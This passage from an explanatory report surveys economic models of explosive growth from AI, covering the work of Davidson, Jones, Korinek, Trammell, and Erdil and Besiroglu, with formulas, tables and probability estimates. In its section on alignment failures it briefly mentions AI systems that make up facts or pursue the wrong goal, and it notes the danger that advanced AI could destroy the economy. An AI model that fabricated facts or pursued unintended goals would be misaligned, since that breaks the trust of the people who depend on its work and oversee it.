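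The formula for partial automation given earlier shows what each figure assumes. If half of all tasks remain and the inputs to them stay fixed, output rises by a factor of

2^(σ/(1−σ)).

With σ = 2/3 the exponent is 2, which gives Davidson's fourfold increase in output. For an increase of 50%, the exponent must be log₂ 1.5, or about 0.585, which makes σ about 0.37. If displaced workers and machines can move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets twice the input, and output is twice what it would be without the move. Output then at least doubles whatever σ is, so no value of σ gives an increase of only 50%.

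| σ | Gain if other inputs stay put | Must arrive within | Gain if other inputs move | Must arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | None | – | 2-fold | 2.6 years |
| 0.37 | 1.5-fold | 1.5 years | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2.6 years | 4-fold | 5.3 years |
| 2/3 | 4-fold | 5.3 years | 8-fold | 7.9 years |

For growth to average 30% a year, AI would have to transform half the economy in about 18 months on Jones's figure, or in a little over five years on Davidson's. Davidson's deadline would be nearly eight years if workers and machines could move. Over ten years, Jones's 50% gain would add about 4% a year to growth and Davidson's fourfold gain about 15%, so even Davidson's figure gives explosive growth only if AI spreads far faster than electricity did.

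Jones did not show his working, so he may not have used a σ of 0.37. His wording could describe an economy in which AI already does half the tasks and then becomes infinitely productive. In that case displaced workers would already have moved, and leaving out the gain from their moving would make sense. Those tasks might also account for less than half of spending, since cheap machines do them. If they accounted for a third, σ = 0.5 would give exactly 50%. The two men may therefore have disagreed less about σ than it appears from the figures.

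They also disagreed about timing. Davidson expected a large rise in output before Baumol's effect set in, but Jones saw no reason for a delay, since prices fall as soon as quantities rise. Jones is right about prices, but output can still grow a lot while they fall. If σ = 2/3, inputs cannot move between tasks, and AI doubles the input to half of all tasks, spending on those tasks drops from 50% of the total to 41%, yet output rises by 37%. With ten times the input, their share of spending is 24% and output is 2.3 times the original. With a hundred times the input, their share is 9% and output is 3.3 times the original. Baumol's effect operates from the start, and the fourfold limit already includes it.

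Davidson added that once people had all the services they wanted, AI might turn to other work. He suggested research into greatly extending human life, for which people might pay a great deal, and robots for construction. If AI kept opening up new areas like these, the fourfold gain would be the first of several. That depends on AI eventually doing the kinds of work that Jones expected to remain slow.

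### Growth in whose output?

Korinek, another invited reviewer, questions whether the change would show up in GWP at all. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of an earlier draft, he points out that GDP counts what people consume and what they invest in. Most of what an AI system uses, such as energy and server maintenance, counts only as an input to something else. He imagines two islands that trade with each other. Humans on one sell oil to AIs on the other, whose technology improves very quickly, and buy AI services in return. Output on the AI island nearly doubles every year. Human GDP rises only modestly, because AI services are a small part of what people buy and the AIs' demand raises energy prices.

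In one of Korinek's central scenarios, AI takes off while human GDP stagnates. A threshold of 30% growth in GWP would not detect this. But he notes that a new server farm counts in GDP as investment. If the AI economy grew mainly by building data centres and power stations, much of that growth would count too. His scenario would occur only if most of the AIs' activity were left out of GDP.

Like Jones, Korinek was wary of the historical trend. He wrote that anyone who had extrapolated the size of living things from single cells to dinosaurs would expect animals by now to be tall enough to reach the moon. Ben Garfinkel, who also reviewed a draft, had expressed similar doubts when discussing *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He thought it would be surprising if a model with one variable could describe ten thousand years of growth. Korinek still took seriously the possibility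 of very fast growth for a limited time. He advised watching for increasing returns to all the inputs an economy can accumulate, not only to labour, and Davidson rewrote parts of the report accordingly.

### A decade or a century

By the end of their exchange, Jones and Davidson were closer on how long 30% growth might last than on whether it would happen. Jones observed that a century of it would make people about 250 billion times richer, which he considered practically the same as infinite growth. If Davidson meant a limited period, perhaps a decade, Jones said, "then things seem more plausible". Davidson agreed that 30% growth is less plausible over longer periods, although he thought it might last longer in Korinek's AI economy than in the human one.

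Even a decade of 30% growth would raise output almost fourteenfold, more than any of the gains from automating half of all tasks. With σ = 2/3, AI would need to take over 58% of tasks if workers and machines could move freely, and 73% if they could not. With σ = 0.37, those shares would rise to 81% and 99%.

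## Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models

Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey growth models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and set out what each one implies if AI takes over production, research or both. They give no probabilities, and their scope is broader than that of Benjamin Jones and Davidson, who argued about particular values of σ and particular machines. They first circulated the survey in 2020, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published it in 2026. In that time they became more confident about the effect of automating production. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that it "typically speeds up growth". By September 2025 they had concluded that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions.

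Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative if it makes capital a good enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth. Cotra's definition assumed fast growth, but under theirs it has to be derived from a model.

### Four possible outcomes

In the long run, AI could leave the growth rate unchanged or raise it to a higher constant level. It could also make the growth rate rise by some percentage each year, which economists call double-exponential growth. Output would still be finite at every date. The most extreme outcome is hyperbolic growth, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. If output takes 23 years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 46 years.

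These categories describe the shape of the growth path and are little help in judging whether growth passes 30%. A higher constant rate could be 4% or 40%. A growth rate that starts at 3% and rises by 1.5% of its current value each year takes about 155 years to reach 30%.

### Automating production

Suppose AI and robots can do all the work of producing goods, while technology improves at a pace that AI does not affect. In the simplest model,

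Y = AK + BL,

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. Since output can be turned into machines, A is also the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. With A fixed, the economy approaches the constant growth rate in Davidson's formula, g = sA − δ. If A improves, the growth rate keeps rising.

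This can happen even if machines don't replace people perfectly, as long as σ between capital and labour is above 1 and machines are reasonably productive. This σ is different from the one between tasks. Driving and cooking may be poor substitutes for each other, but if robots can do both, robots and people are perfect substitutes. Today σ between capital and labour is at or below 1, so growth has depended on technology that makes workers more productive, at about 2% a year.

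People might respond to rapid growth by saving less. Trammell and Korinek show that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, unless people become much less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

Growth in this model can still take a long time to reach 30%. In Davidson's figures, a quarter of output is invested and 5% of capital wears out each year. With those figures and technology improving by 1.5% a year, growth starts at 5% and takes 84 years to reach 30% if a dollar of machines yields 40 cents of output a year. If it yields a dollar, growth starts at 20% and takes 23 years. The survey puts both economies in the same category, though only the second would have explosive growth within a generation.

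Production also uses land and minerals, which nobody can make more of. Trammell and Korinek mostly assume that these resources keep a constant share of income. If capital's share is a, and capital grows in step with output in the long run, then

g = g_A + a·g, so g = g_A / (1 − a),

where g_A is the growth rate of technology. With technology improving by 1.5% a year and capital's share at 33%, the economy grows at about 2.2%. If automation raises capital's share to 95% and leaves 5% for natural resources, long-run growth is 30%.

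The economy approaches that rate slowly. With the same investment and depreciation as before, and a dollar of capital yielding 40 cents at the start, growth begins at about 6% and takes about 64 years to reach even 15%. If the new machines were much more productive from the start, growth would be high from the start too. For growth this century, that starting productivity matters more than the long-run rate, but the survey does not estimate it.

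If natural resources were a bottleneck, with σ below 1, they would eventually limit output no matter how many machines there were. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and that share is not noticeably rising. People also use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

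In one of their models, full automation could happen even if robots never got cheaper. Firms start building robot workers once capital per worker is high enough, because human labour is expensive by then. If capital receives a third of income, a $1 million robot that can do everything a worker does is worth building once capital per worker passes $500,000. This makes full automation likely eventually, but the model does not predict when.

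Trammell has looked for signs that machines are already close to making themselves. In an October 2025 interview with Epoch AI, he described tracing each dollar spent on a product back through its supply chain to see how much goes to owners of capital and how much to workers. If all of it went to capital, production could continue without people. For semiconductors, the split is about half and half and has hardly changed, although the detailed American data come out only every five years.

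### Automating research

If AI does the research but people still make the goods, the outcome depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the standard semi-endogenous model, technology grows at a rate proportional to

A^(−β) × X^λ,

where A is now the level of technology, X is research effort, and β, which Davidson wrote as 1 − φ, is larger if ideas get harder to find more quickly. λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they get in each other's way. The ratio r = λ/β gives the number of times technology doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the United States is about one third, so technology doubles once for every three doublings of research.

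When machines do the research, they restore the feedback loop between ideas and output. If r is above 1, each round is stronger than the last, and the model reaches infinite output at a finite date. If r is below 1, each round is weaker, and lasting growth still needs a growing population. Automation then raises long-run technology growth from r times population growth to r/(1 − r) times population growth. If r is one third and population grows by 1% a year, technology growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

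A temporary burst of growth could be much larger. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months, and it would have room to keep expanding for some time, since computers and similar equipment account for less than 2% of American GDP. The faster growth would become permanent if the virtual researchers worked out how to automate production.

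An estimate based on human researchers may also be too low for AI. When a country hires more scientists, it has to take less able ones, whereas it can copy its best AI model as often as it likes. Without that decline in ability, r may be about three fifths, still below 1. A single larger AI system might also do better than many separate minds that can exchange ideas only by talking and writing. Davidson had already pointed out that r has been above 1 for chips and software. But AI may need to learn from what happens in the wider economy, in which case more virtual researchers would not help much until the economy produced more to learn from.

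Trammell thinks the standard model is wrong about very large research teams. In the Epoch interview, he gave the example of engineers improving an assembly line. More engineers make faster progress, but there is a limit to what any number of them can achieve in five minutes. The standard model has no such limit. If there is one, automated research raises growth towards a ceiling, although better ways for AI systems to work together could raise that ceiling. He returned to this problem in a July 2026 report on how far millions of virtual researchers could divide up and recombine their work (listed on Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell* page).

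In other models, the need for profit limits growth. A firm pays for an invention because it expects to stay ahead of its rivals for a while. If AI made inventions arrive too quickly, no firm would stay ahead long enough to recover its costs. Faster research may therefore leave growth unchanged in these models, and in one of them partial automation lowers it.

### Automating both

When AI automates both, output becomes infinite at a finite date if the economy passes the tipping point that Davidson used. In the survey's symbols, the condition is

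ξ / (1 − α) > β.

Here α and ξ are roughly capital's shares in production and in research. If machines can do all of production, α is 1, and the condition holds for any positive ξ, however steeply returns to research diminish. If natural resources keep a 5% share of production, α is 0.95. With a β of 3, ξ has to exceed only 0.15, so machines would not have to do most of the research.

The table puts the cases together, with population growing slowly.

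| What AI automates | Condition | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the work | σ between capital and labour stays at or below 1 | Still depends on technology that makes workers more productive |
| Production | No fixed resource | The growth rate keeps rising |
| Production | Natural resources keep a constant share | Higher constant rate |
| Research | r below 1 | Higher constant rate |
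| Research | r equal to 1 | The growth rate keeps rising |
| Research | r above 1 | Infinite output at a finite date |
| Research | Hard limit on parallel work | Higher constant rate |
| Research | Profits limit the pace of invention | May rise, fall or stay the same |
| Both | Most cases | Infinite output at a finite date |
| Both | Natural resources keep a constant share, and research responds very weakly | Higher constant rate, or a rate that keeps rising |
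| Both | Natural resources are a true bottleneck | Same as for research alone, after a period of acceleration |

The rows on research treat it as a single activity, but AI could automate some fields long before others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek co-wrote, models several research sectors whose discoveries help one another. Better chips, for instance, speed up work on software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if together these two effects outweigh the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years.

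This makes the case for explosive growth from research automation much stronger than Bloom's economy-wide estimate suggests. However, the six years start when software research is fully automated, and the figure comes from a simple simulation. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change the result if tasks are automated fast enough, which is the condition Jones and Davidson had disagreed about. The model is also semi-endogenous, and the standard model of that kind lacks the limit on parallel research that worries Trammell.

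### Wages when labour's share disappears

Once machines can do everything, nearly all the extra income goes to their owners, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages can still rise. If output grows a hundredfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 1%, the average wage rises by two thirds. If the share falls to 0.1% instead, the average wage drops by more than 80%.

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have different skills from existing workers, both groups benefit from trading with each other, and the existing workers' total wages rise. This corresponds to a finite σ above 1, and in the simplest model wages then grow rapidly along with output. If robots are perfect substitutes for workers, adding more of them does not change wages. Workers then gain only from technology that makes people more productive, so wages can stagnate.

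Better robots can even lower wages, because investors may stop buying the equipment that people work with and buy robots instead. In an example where equipment would earn a third of the income in the human sector, wages fall unless technology for human workers improves more than half as fast as robots do. If robots get 10% better every year, that technology has to improve by more than 5% a year.

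Scarce land worsens the outlook for workers because, as machines multiply, each unit of human or robot work has less land to go with it. If research improves only machines, and natural resources keep 5% of income, wages rise in the long run only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below 20. If capital and labour are perfect substitutes, wages fall towards zero. The survey therefore reaches a fairly firm conclusion about labour's share of income but none about wages. Some demand for people could survive in childcare, sport or religious services, much as people still spend money on horses and sailboats.

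### Objections inside and outside the models

Many objections to explosive growth correspond to a parameter or an assumption in these models. The parameter σ determines how much bottleneck tasks limit growth, β captures diminishing returns to research, and scarce resources enter as a fixed input. Critics of Davidson's argument who accept this framework therefore have to say which of these they dispute, and the table shows how much the models' results depend on it.

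The models leave out regulation, political resistance, and the delays in building mines, factories and power stations, since savings turn into working machines immediately. Trammell and Korinek discuss the danger that advanced AI could destroy the economy, but they do not model it. A result such as "the growth rate keeps rising" therefore describes where an economy would head if nothing outside the model interfered, and it gives no date. Korinek has since worked on the near term with other economists. In the mildest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

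Trammell gives his own view of the missing obstacles in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026). He finds it plausible that slow adoption and internationally coordinated rules could hold growth back considerably for two or three decades. He does not expect occupational licensing to hold it back forever, because some country or region would eventually let machines do every job.

### What real GDP misses

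The survey's models treat output as a single quantity. Trammell now considers this a serious weakness, because real GDP combines many goods whose importance changes over time. Statisticians calculate its growth as

g = Σ wᵢgᵢ,

where gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i and wᵢ is that good's share of spending. In his example, people at first consume only food, and its quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, which grow by 1% a year. There is only so much pleasure to get from more food, so people gradually spend more of their income on music. When half their spending goes on each, real GDP grows by 3%, and in the long run by 1%. Everyone has as much food as before and music as well, yet growth is slower than if nobody had invented the quartet.

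The same thing could happen after full automation. Trammell constructs an economy in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, one after another. By the time a good becomes free, people have moved all their spending on it to newer goods that are still scarce, so measured growth never changes even though the output of each good grows without limit. He compares this to books, where anyone can have as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books.

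This resembles Baumol's cost disease, but it can happen even if AI does every task. It also differs from Korinek's two-island story, in which GDP leaves out much of what AIs do. Here statisticians could measure every good perfectly and still report modest growth. Measured GDP also depends on the order of events. If people invented quartets and later gave them up, they would end with the same food as people who never had them, but their measured real GDP would be lower.

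The examples prove that full automation does not have to produce 30% growth in GWP. They don't show how likely it is to fall short, which depends on which goods people invent and how quickly production of them grows. Trammell told Epoch that it would be "pretty weird" if this effect kept growth as low as it is today indefinitely. Because of this effect, growth could be only 10% or 15%, below the 30% threshold, during a transformation as large as the one Davidson had in mind.

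### Trammell's odds

If real GDP did behave like a single quantity, Trammell thinks its growth could go far beyond 30%. Some octopuses produce about 250,000 young in a year, and he takes this as a lower bound on how fast machines could eventually copy themselves. Copying at that rate would allow growth millions of times faster than today's. Like Davidson's example of bacteria, this shows only that very fast copying is possible, and an octopus egg is much easier to make than a chip factory. Assuming full automation, Trammell's middle 50% range for peak growth runs from ten to a trillion times today's rate.

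He puts the chance at about one in three that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, governance or the human touch, permanently holds growth below ten times today's rate. In the remaining two thirds of cases, he thinks there is a one in four chance that growth peaks at or below that level anyway. Together these give

1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2.

His probability that peak growth exceeds roughly 30% a year is therefore also about one half. He counts a peak only if it lasts long enough for output to grow tenfold, which takes almost nine years at 30%. He sets no deadline and does not separately allow for the possibility that nobody builds capable enough AI.

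In the 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell had called growth at ten times today's rate within five decades "more likely than not", and that judgement allowed for the possibility that AI and robots fall short. Davidson's 60% is not directly comparable, because it uses a stricter test and assumes that a virtual worker arrives. Trammell's estimate of one half is somewhat lower, but he bases it partly on doubts about real GDP that Davidson's estimate did not include.

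## Epoch's review by Erdil and Besiroglu

Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier reached roughly Trammell's odds by a different method. They set out three arguments for explosive growth and nine objections, and judged how likely each objection was to prevent it. They put the overall chance at about one half, assuming AI capable of full automation arrives. Their review is not a fully independent check on Davidson's report, since Open Philanthropy supported both and Davidson gave feedback on theirs. They say they searched harder for reasons against explosive growth than for reasons to expect it, and still ended up more favourable to the idea than economists generally seem to be.

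### How strong increasing returns have to be

Suppose AI can replace people in research as well as in production. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = AK^β,

where A is technology and K stands for everything an economy can build more of, including AI workers. Growth then accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1.

The ratio λ/φ, which Trammell and Korinek call r, is about 0.32 according to Bloom and colleagues' data. Here β, which stood for other things in earlier formulas, measures how much output rises when an economy doubles its machines and AI workers without any new ideas. If output doubles too, β is 1. For growth to accelerate, β only has to exceed 0.68.

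With β at 1, doubling all the inputs doubles output, and the doubled research effort eventually improves technology by about 25%, so output rises 2.5-fold. With β at 0.68, doubling the inputs raises output by only 60%, and the better technology brings the total to exactly double. Roughly speaking, nearly a third of production could depend on land and other things that nobody can make more of, and growth would still not slow down.

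This is Davidson's tipping point in another form. His figure was 0.75 because he required machines to have that share in both production and research, while Erdil and Besiroglu let the economy buy as much research as it can pay for. On the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu said that estimates of β for the United States are close to 1 or slightly lower. However, those estimates come from an economy in which people do most of the work, and some other input could become the bottleneck once people no longer do.

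The condition also does not specify when growth would become explosive. If β and λ are both 1, the growth rate on the model's long-run path rises tenfold only after output has risen about 13,000-fold. An economy that joined this path at 3% growth would need more than 120 years to reach 30%. Explosive growth this century would therefore require something to raise growth well above 3% soon after full automation.

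### What an AI worker would have to cost

A rapidly growing number of AI workers could do that even if technology stood still. For this case, Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3,

where L counts human and AI workers, K is other capital and A is fixed. Society invests a share s of its output, and each additional AI worker costs c dollars. Growth is fastest if 70% of the investment goes to AI workers and 30% to other capital. To find A, they use American figures for 2019, which were about $20 trillion of output, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. In the long run, and ignoring wear and tear, the economy grows each year by about

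g = 1,262 × s / c^0.7.

This reaches 30% if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

To estimate c, they use Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate for Open Philanthropy that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 computer operations a second. At the hardware prices they use, that much computing costs about $15,000. A saving rate of 20%, in line with past rates in Western countries, is then enough.

The result is sensitive to the cost, as the following figures from their formula show.

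| Cost of adding an AI worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | 4% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $37,500 | 38% |
| $115,000 | 83% |
| $150,000 | 100% |

The $15,000 estimate looks low even on their own assumptions. Their example is a $30,000 chip that uses another $30,000 of electricity over three years and does the work of 1.6 brains. Each worker would therefore cost about $19,000 for the chip alone and $37,500 with the electricity. If every AI worker also needed a $100,000 industrial robot, the cost at their original estimate would be $115,000, and society would have to invest 83% of its output. The bottom row corresponds to a brain that does ten times as much computing as they assume, which is consistent with Carlsmith's higher estimates. They concede that explosive growth would then look unlikely at the prices they used. If about a third of the equipment wears out each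 year, the saving rate at $15,000 has to be about 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

On the other hand, hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, a rate that makes computing ten times cheaper in a little over eight years. A tenfold fall in c raises growth fivefold. Better software might also do a person's work with far less computing than a brain needs. The calculation leaves out the effect of demand, which would raise chip prices for a while. It therefore shows that growth above 30% is possible if AI workers become cheap, but the $15,000 figure deserves little trust.

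Erdil and Besiroglu also consider whose consumption counts toward GWP, a problem close to the one Korinek raised. Doubling the world's population would roughly double its output without making anyone richer. But if statisticians leave out what AIs consume, extra AI workers raise GWP only through investment or by making people richer. Their answer is much like Davidson's about the millionaires, but they accept that making people richer would be considerably harder if AI did not also speed up research.

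### Large gains from partial automation

The review's remaining argument is that a level effect could be large and fast enough to push growth above 30% a year even if people kept some tasks. If people keep 10% of tasks and σ is 1/3, output rises 32-fold, provided that workers and machines can move to the tasks that remain. Growth of 30% a year would take about 13 years to produce that gain, so automating 90% of tasks within a decade would be enough to exceed that rate.

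But the formula assumes almost unlimited AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could simulate at most about 100 million workers, fewer than the American labour force. They advise against relying on this argument if the other two fail. That seems right, since the formula's assumption is wrong if AI workers are scarce or expensive.

### Nine objections and their labels

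Appendix A of the review defines seven probability labels. "Exceptionally unlikely" means below 1%, "very unlikely" 1–10%, "unlikely" 10–33%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "likely" 66–90%, "very likely" 90–99%, and "virtually certain" above 99%. In the table, each label refers to the chance that the objection would prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Label | Main reason for doubting it |
|---|---|---|
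| Regulation holds AI back | Unlikely | Countries would have to cooperate for decades against strong incentives |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | The world uses a small part of the available land and energy |
| Automation is slow | Unlikely | The last tasks bring the largest gains |
| Alignment failures limit the use of AI | Unlikely | Output can rise a great deal even if people keep some tasks |
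| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | Growth needs only a small contribution from research |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | GDP estimates show little bias so far |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely | The preference would have to be very strong and cover many tasks |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them made labour accumulable |
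| Physics limits output | Very unlikely | The limits are very far away |

In its summary of the review, Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, the institute names regulation, slow automation and alignment as the strongest objections.

### If automation takes decades

AI might take over office work long before it can do most physical work. If the hardest tasks need far more computing power or data than the easiest, the gains could arrive over many decades. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, output rises 10,000-fold over 80 years, which is only 12% a year. They find this one of the more convincing objections and suggest general-purpose robots as a plausible cause of the delay.

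They have two replies. One draws on studies of the computing power needed to train AI systems. The largest plausible gap they know of between AI that noticeably affects the economy and AI that can do everything is a factor of about ten billion. They expect better hardware, better software and more spending to close even that gap in 30 to 40 years. This is not quite enough by itself, because a 10,000-fold gain over 40 years averages 26% a year. The gain would have to arrive within 35 years to average 30%.

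They also reply that most of the growth would come near the end of automation. When σ is below 1, the last tasks to be automated are the last bottlenecks, so automating them raises output the most. Suppose σ is 0.5, AI automates 1% of all tasks every year for a century, and each automated task gets a hundred times its former input. If inputs to the other tasks stay constant, output only doubles in the first 50 years and is about nine times its original level after 90. It then rises to a hundred times its original level over the last ten years, and growth exceeds 30% in each of the last three.

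Even a century of automation could therefore end in explosive growth by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, which requires only one year above the threshold. That growth would not meet the stricter test in Davidson's appendix, which requires more than ten years. The example also assumes that the last tasks are no slower to automate than the first. If they are the hardest, the economy might automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, which gives steady growth with no final burst in the model of Aghion and colleagues.

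### Alignment failures and the preference for human work

Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Firms would hesitate to give important work to a system that makes up facts or pursues the wrong goal, however capable it is. They might keep people to check its work, or limit what it can decide by itself. Erdil and Besiroglu treat these responses as an increase in f, the share of tasks that people keep. A preference for human work has the same effect. People still watch human chess players although computers play better, and they may want human teachers and therapists too.

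Erdil and Besiroglu seem to contradict themselves about whether growth can be explosive if people keep 25% of tasks and σ is about 1/3. In their discussion of alignment, they write that these conditions could quite plausibly prevent it. When they discuss preferences, they treat the same values as a pessimistic case and find that output would still rise eightfold. They round this up to tenfold and call it enough for explosive growth if it happens in less than a decade.

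Both statements can be true, because the same gain can arrive quickly or slowly. At 30% growth a year, output takes 7.9 years to rise eightfold. If the rise takes ten years, growth averages 23% a year, and if it takes twenty, growth averages 11%. Explosive growth in this case depends on whether AI automates three quarters of all tasks within about eight years, and neither f nor σ determines how long that takes.

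Automation might be slower if the obstacle is alignment. A preference for human therapists would not delay the automation of warehouses, but firms that could not trust their AI systems would probably introduce them cautiously everywhere, and fixing the faults would take time. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that research delays could be long but do not include them in the calculation. The eightfold gain also assumes that all the people and machines displaced from three quarters of tasks move to the remaining quarter. If none do, output only doubles, and it would have to double in 2.6 years for growth to average thirty percent a year.

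The next table gives their gains for other values and the time in which each would have to occur. The figures depend on the assumption that workers and machines can move.

| Share of tasks that people keep | Gain if σ = 0.33 | Must arrive within | Gain if σ = 0.71 | Must arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89-fold | 17.1 years | 36,000-fold | 40.0 years |
| 10% | 32-fold | 13.2 years | 3,200-fold | 30.7 years |
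| 25% | 8-fold | 7.9 years | 128-fold | 18.5 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu think it more realistic that people will insist on human work for 5–10% of tasks, with a σ of 0.7, so they expect output to rise by a factor of thousands. They don't offer measurements for either value. They add that world output has probably grown about as much since the Industrial Revolution, so anyone who had relied on this objection in the past would have been wrong. That overstates past growth, because output has grown about 3% a year since 1900 and more slowly before that, for a total rise closer to a hundredfold. The objection still looks weak unless people insist on human work for a large part of what they buy, or σ is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

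They also note that AIs might one day own property and buy goods for themselves, perhaps without caring who made the goods. Even if preferences did hold GWP down, energy use, chip production or military strength could still grow explosively. Such growth may well matter more than growth in GWP, but their definition covers only GWP.

### If research is harder than expected

In this framework, only steep diminishing returns to research could keep growth from accelerating. If β is 1, any positive contribution from research makes growth accelerate. If β is 0.9, the ratio λ/φ would have to fall below 0.1 to prevent acceleration, which is less than a third of the estimate from Bloom and colleagues. Even then, enough cheap AI workers could produce growth of 30% a year without any new ideas.

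That fallback depends on research more than it seems to. At $15,000 a worker, it needs an unusually high saving rate once equipment wears out, so it is much stronger if research keeps making computing cheaper. Still, as Davidson noted, returns to research fall less steeply in hardware and software than in the economy as a whole. In the Hear This Idea interview, Besiroglu described how he and his colleagues measured these returns for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. People who propose a change to the program submit a test in which the new version plays the old one. The researchers counted the tests as research effort and measured progress by how much computing each successful change saved. Progress rose slightly less than in proportion to effort, which corresponds to a λ/φ just below 1. That is about three times the figure for the whole economy, but not quite enough for software research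 to keep accelerating without help from the rest of the economy.

### Growth that statistics might miss

Statistical agencies are slow to include new products, and they may collect data too rarely to catch a short burst of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that early GDP estimates in rich countries do not differ systematically from the later, more thorough ones. Leaving out free digital services also seems to matter little. They cite an estimate that counting free content would have added 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth from 1995 to 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%.

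The evidence from revisions is weaker than Erdil and Besiroglu suggest, because comparing early and later figures won't reveal an error if both undervalue a new product in the same way. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect agencies to get better data and larger budgets as the economy grows, which is plausible but hard to test.

Trammell's string quartets raise a problem that better data would not solve. Erdil and Besiroglu show that real GDP grows exactly as fast as consumers' well-being if three conditions hold: the list of goods is fixed, well-being depends on goods through the same formula by which output depends on tasks, and prices reflect what each good is worth to consumers. Trammell's examples violate the first condition because people keep inventing new goods. The "unlikely" label covers only measurement errors, not this problem.

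Erdil and Besiroglu call it "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%) that mismeasurement would prevent explosive growth in a sense they care about. But they define explosive growth by the gross world product that statistical agencies would report, so the relevant probability is the 10–33% they give to the statistical objection.

### Earlier technologies and physical limits

Electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers changed daily life without speeding up growth. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this is a good reason to doubt that any particular new technology will make growth explode. They would not expect even working fusion reactors to do so. In their view, AI that could replace people is different because it would make it possible to accumulate labour, the most important input to production. Besiroglu told the podcast Hear This Idea that labour receives about 65 to 70% of world output.

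This is a fair answer if AI can do almost everything. However, it relies on evidence from growth models rather than from past technologies, and nobody has seen whether those models hold in an economy where labour can be accumulated, except in the distant past. Erdil and Besiroglu concede this when they explain why they are not more confident.

Physical limits such as the speed of light will eventually stop growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that physics would allow about 10^40 computer operations a year on Earth, enough to simulate 10^17 workers, or about ten million times today's population. If each worker needed as much energy as a person now uses, there would be room for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. At 30% a year, that would take 26 to 35 years. The limits therefore allow a long period of explosive growth, but they don't show how quickly people and machines could build the power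 stations and factories. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Damon Binder uses data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a self-replicating economy could double about once a year if labour were free.

### About as likely as not

Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth "about as likely as not" this century if AI capable of full automation arrives in that time. They call estimates below 20% unreasonably low. They also argue that high confidence would be a mistake, because many objections are plausible and the models may not hold so far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

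At first sight, the individual labels point to a lower number. Five objections are "unlikely" and four are "very unlikely". If they were independent and each had the middle probability of its range, the chance that none of them held would be

0.785^5 × 0.945^4 = 0.24.

With the highest probability in each range, the result is 9%, and with the lowest it is 57%.

But the objections are not independent. If AI is very good at solving problems, it will probably find ways around several obstacles at once. A high σ would likewise weaken every objection that depends on people keeping some tasks. Learning that one obstacle is not serious should therefore make the others look less serious. The correct calculation multiplies the chance that the first objection fails by the chance that the second fails *given that the first did*, and so on, and each later chance is higher than it would be if the objections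 were independent. If the objections overlapped as much as possible, so that a less likely one held only when a more likely one did, the chance that none held would be nearly 80%.

Even odds thus lie about midway between complete independence and complete overlap. Erdil and Besiroglu do not estimate how strong the correlation is, so they reach their final figure by judgement rather than calculation. The list of obstacles may also be incomplete, and one that nobody has thought of would lower the odds.

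Epoch AI's summary of the original 2023 version describes the odds as "perhaps slightly better than even", while the July 2024 version uses "about as likely as not", which covers anything from 33 to 66%. This change in wording is too small to show that Erdil and Besiroglu had become more doubtful.

A bigger ambiguity is whether the figure allows for the chance that such AI never arrives. Besides the conditional estimate, the 2024 version gives about even odds that this century will see both widespread automation and explosive growth. If the conditional probability is at most 66% and the combined probability is 50%, the two estimates are compatible only if AI capable of full automation has at least a 76% chance of arriving this century.

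### Their views since the review

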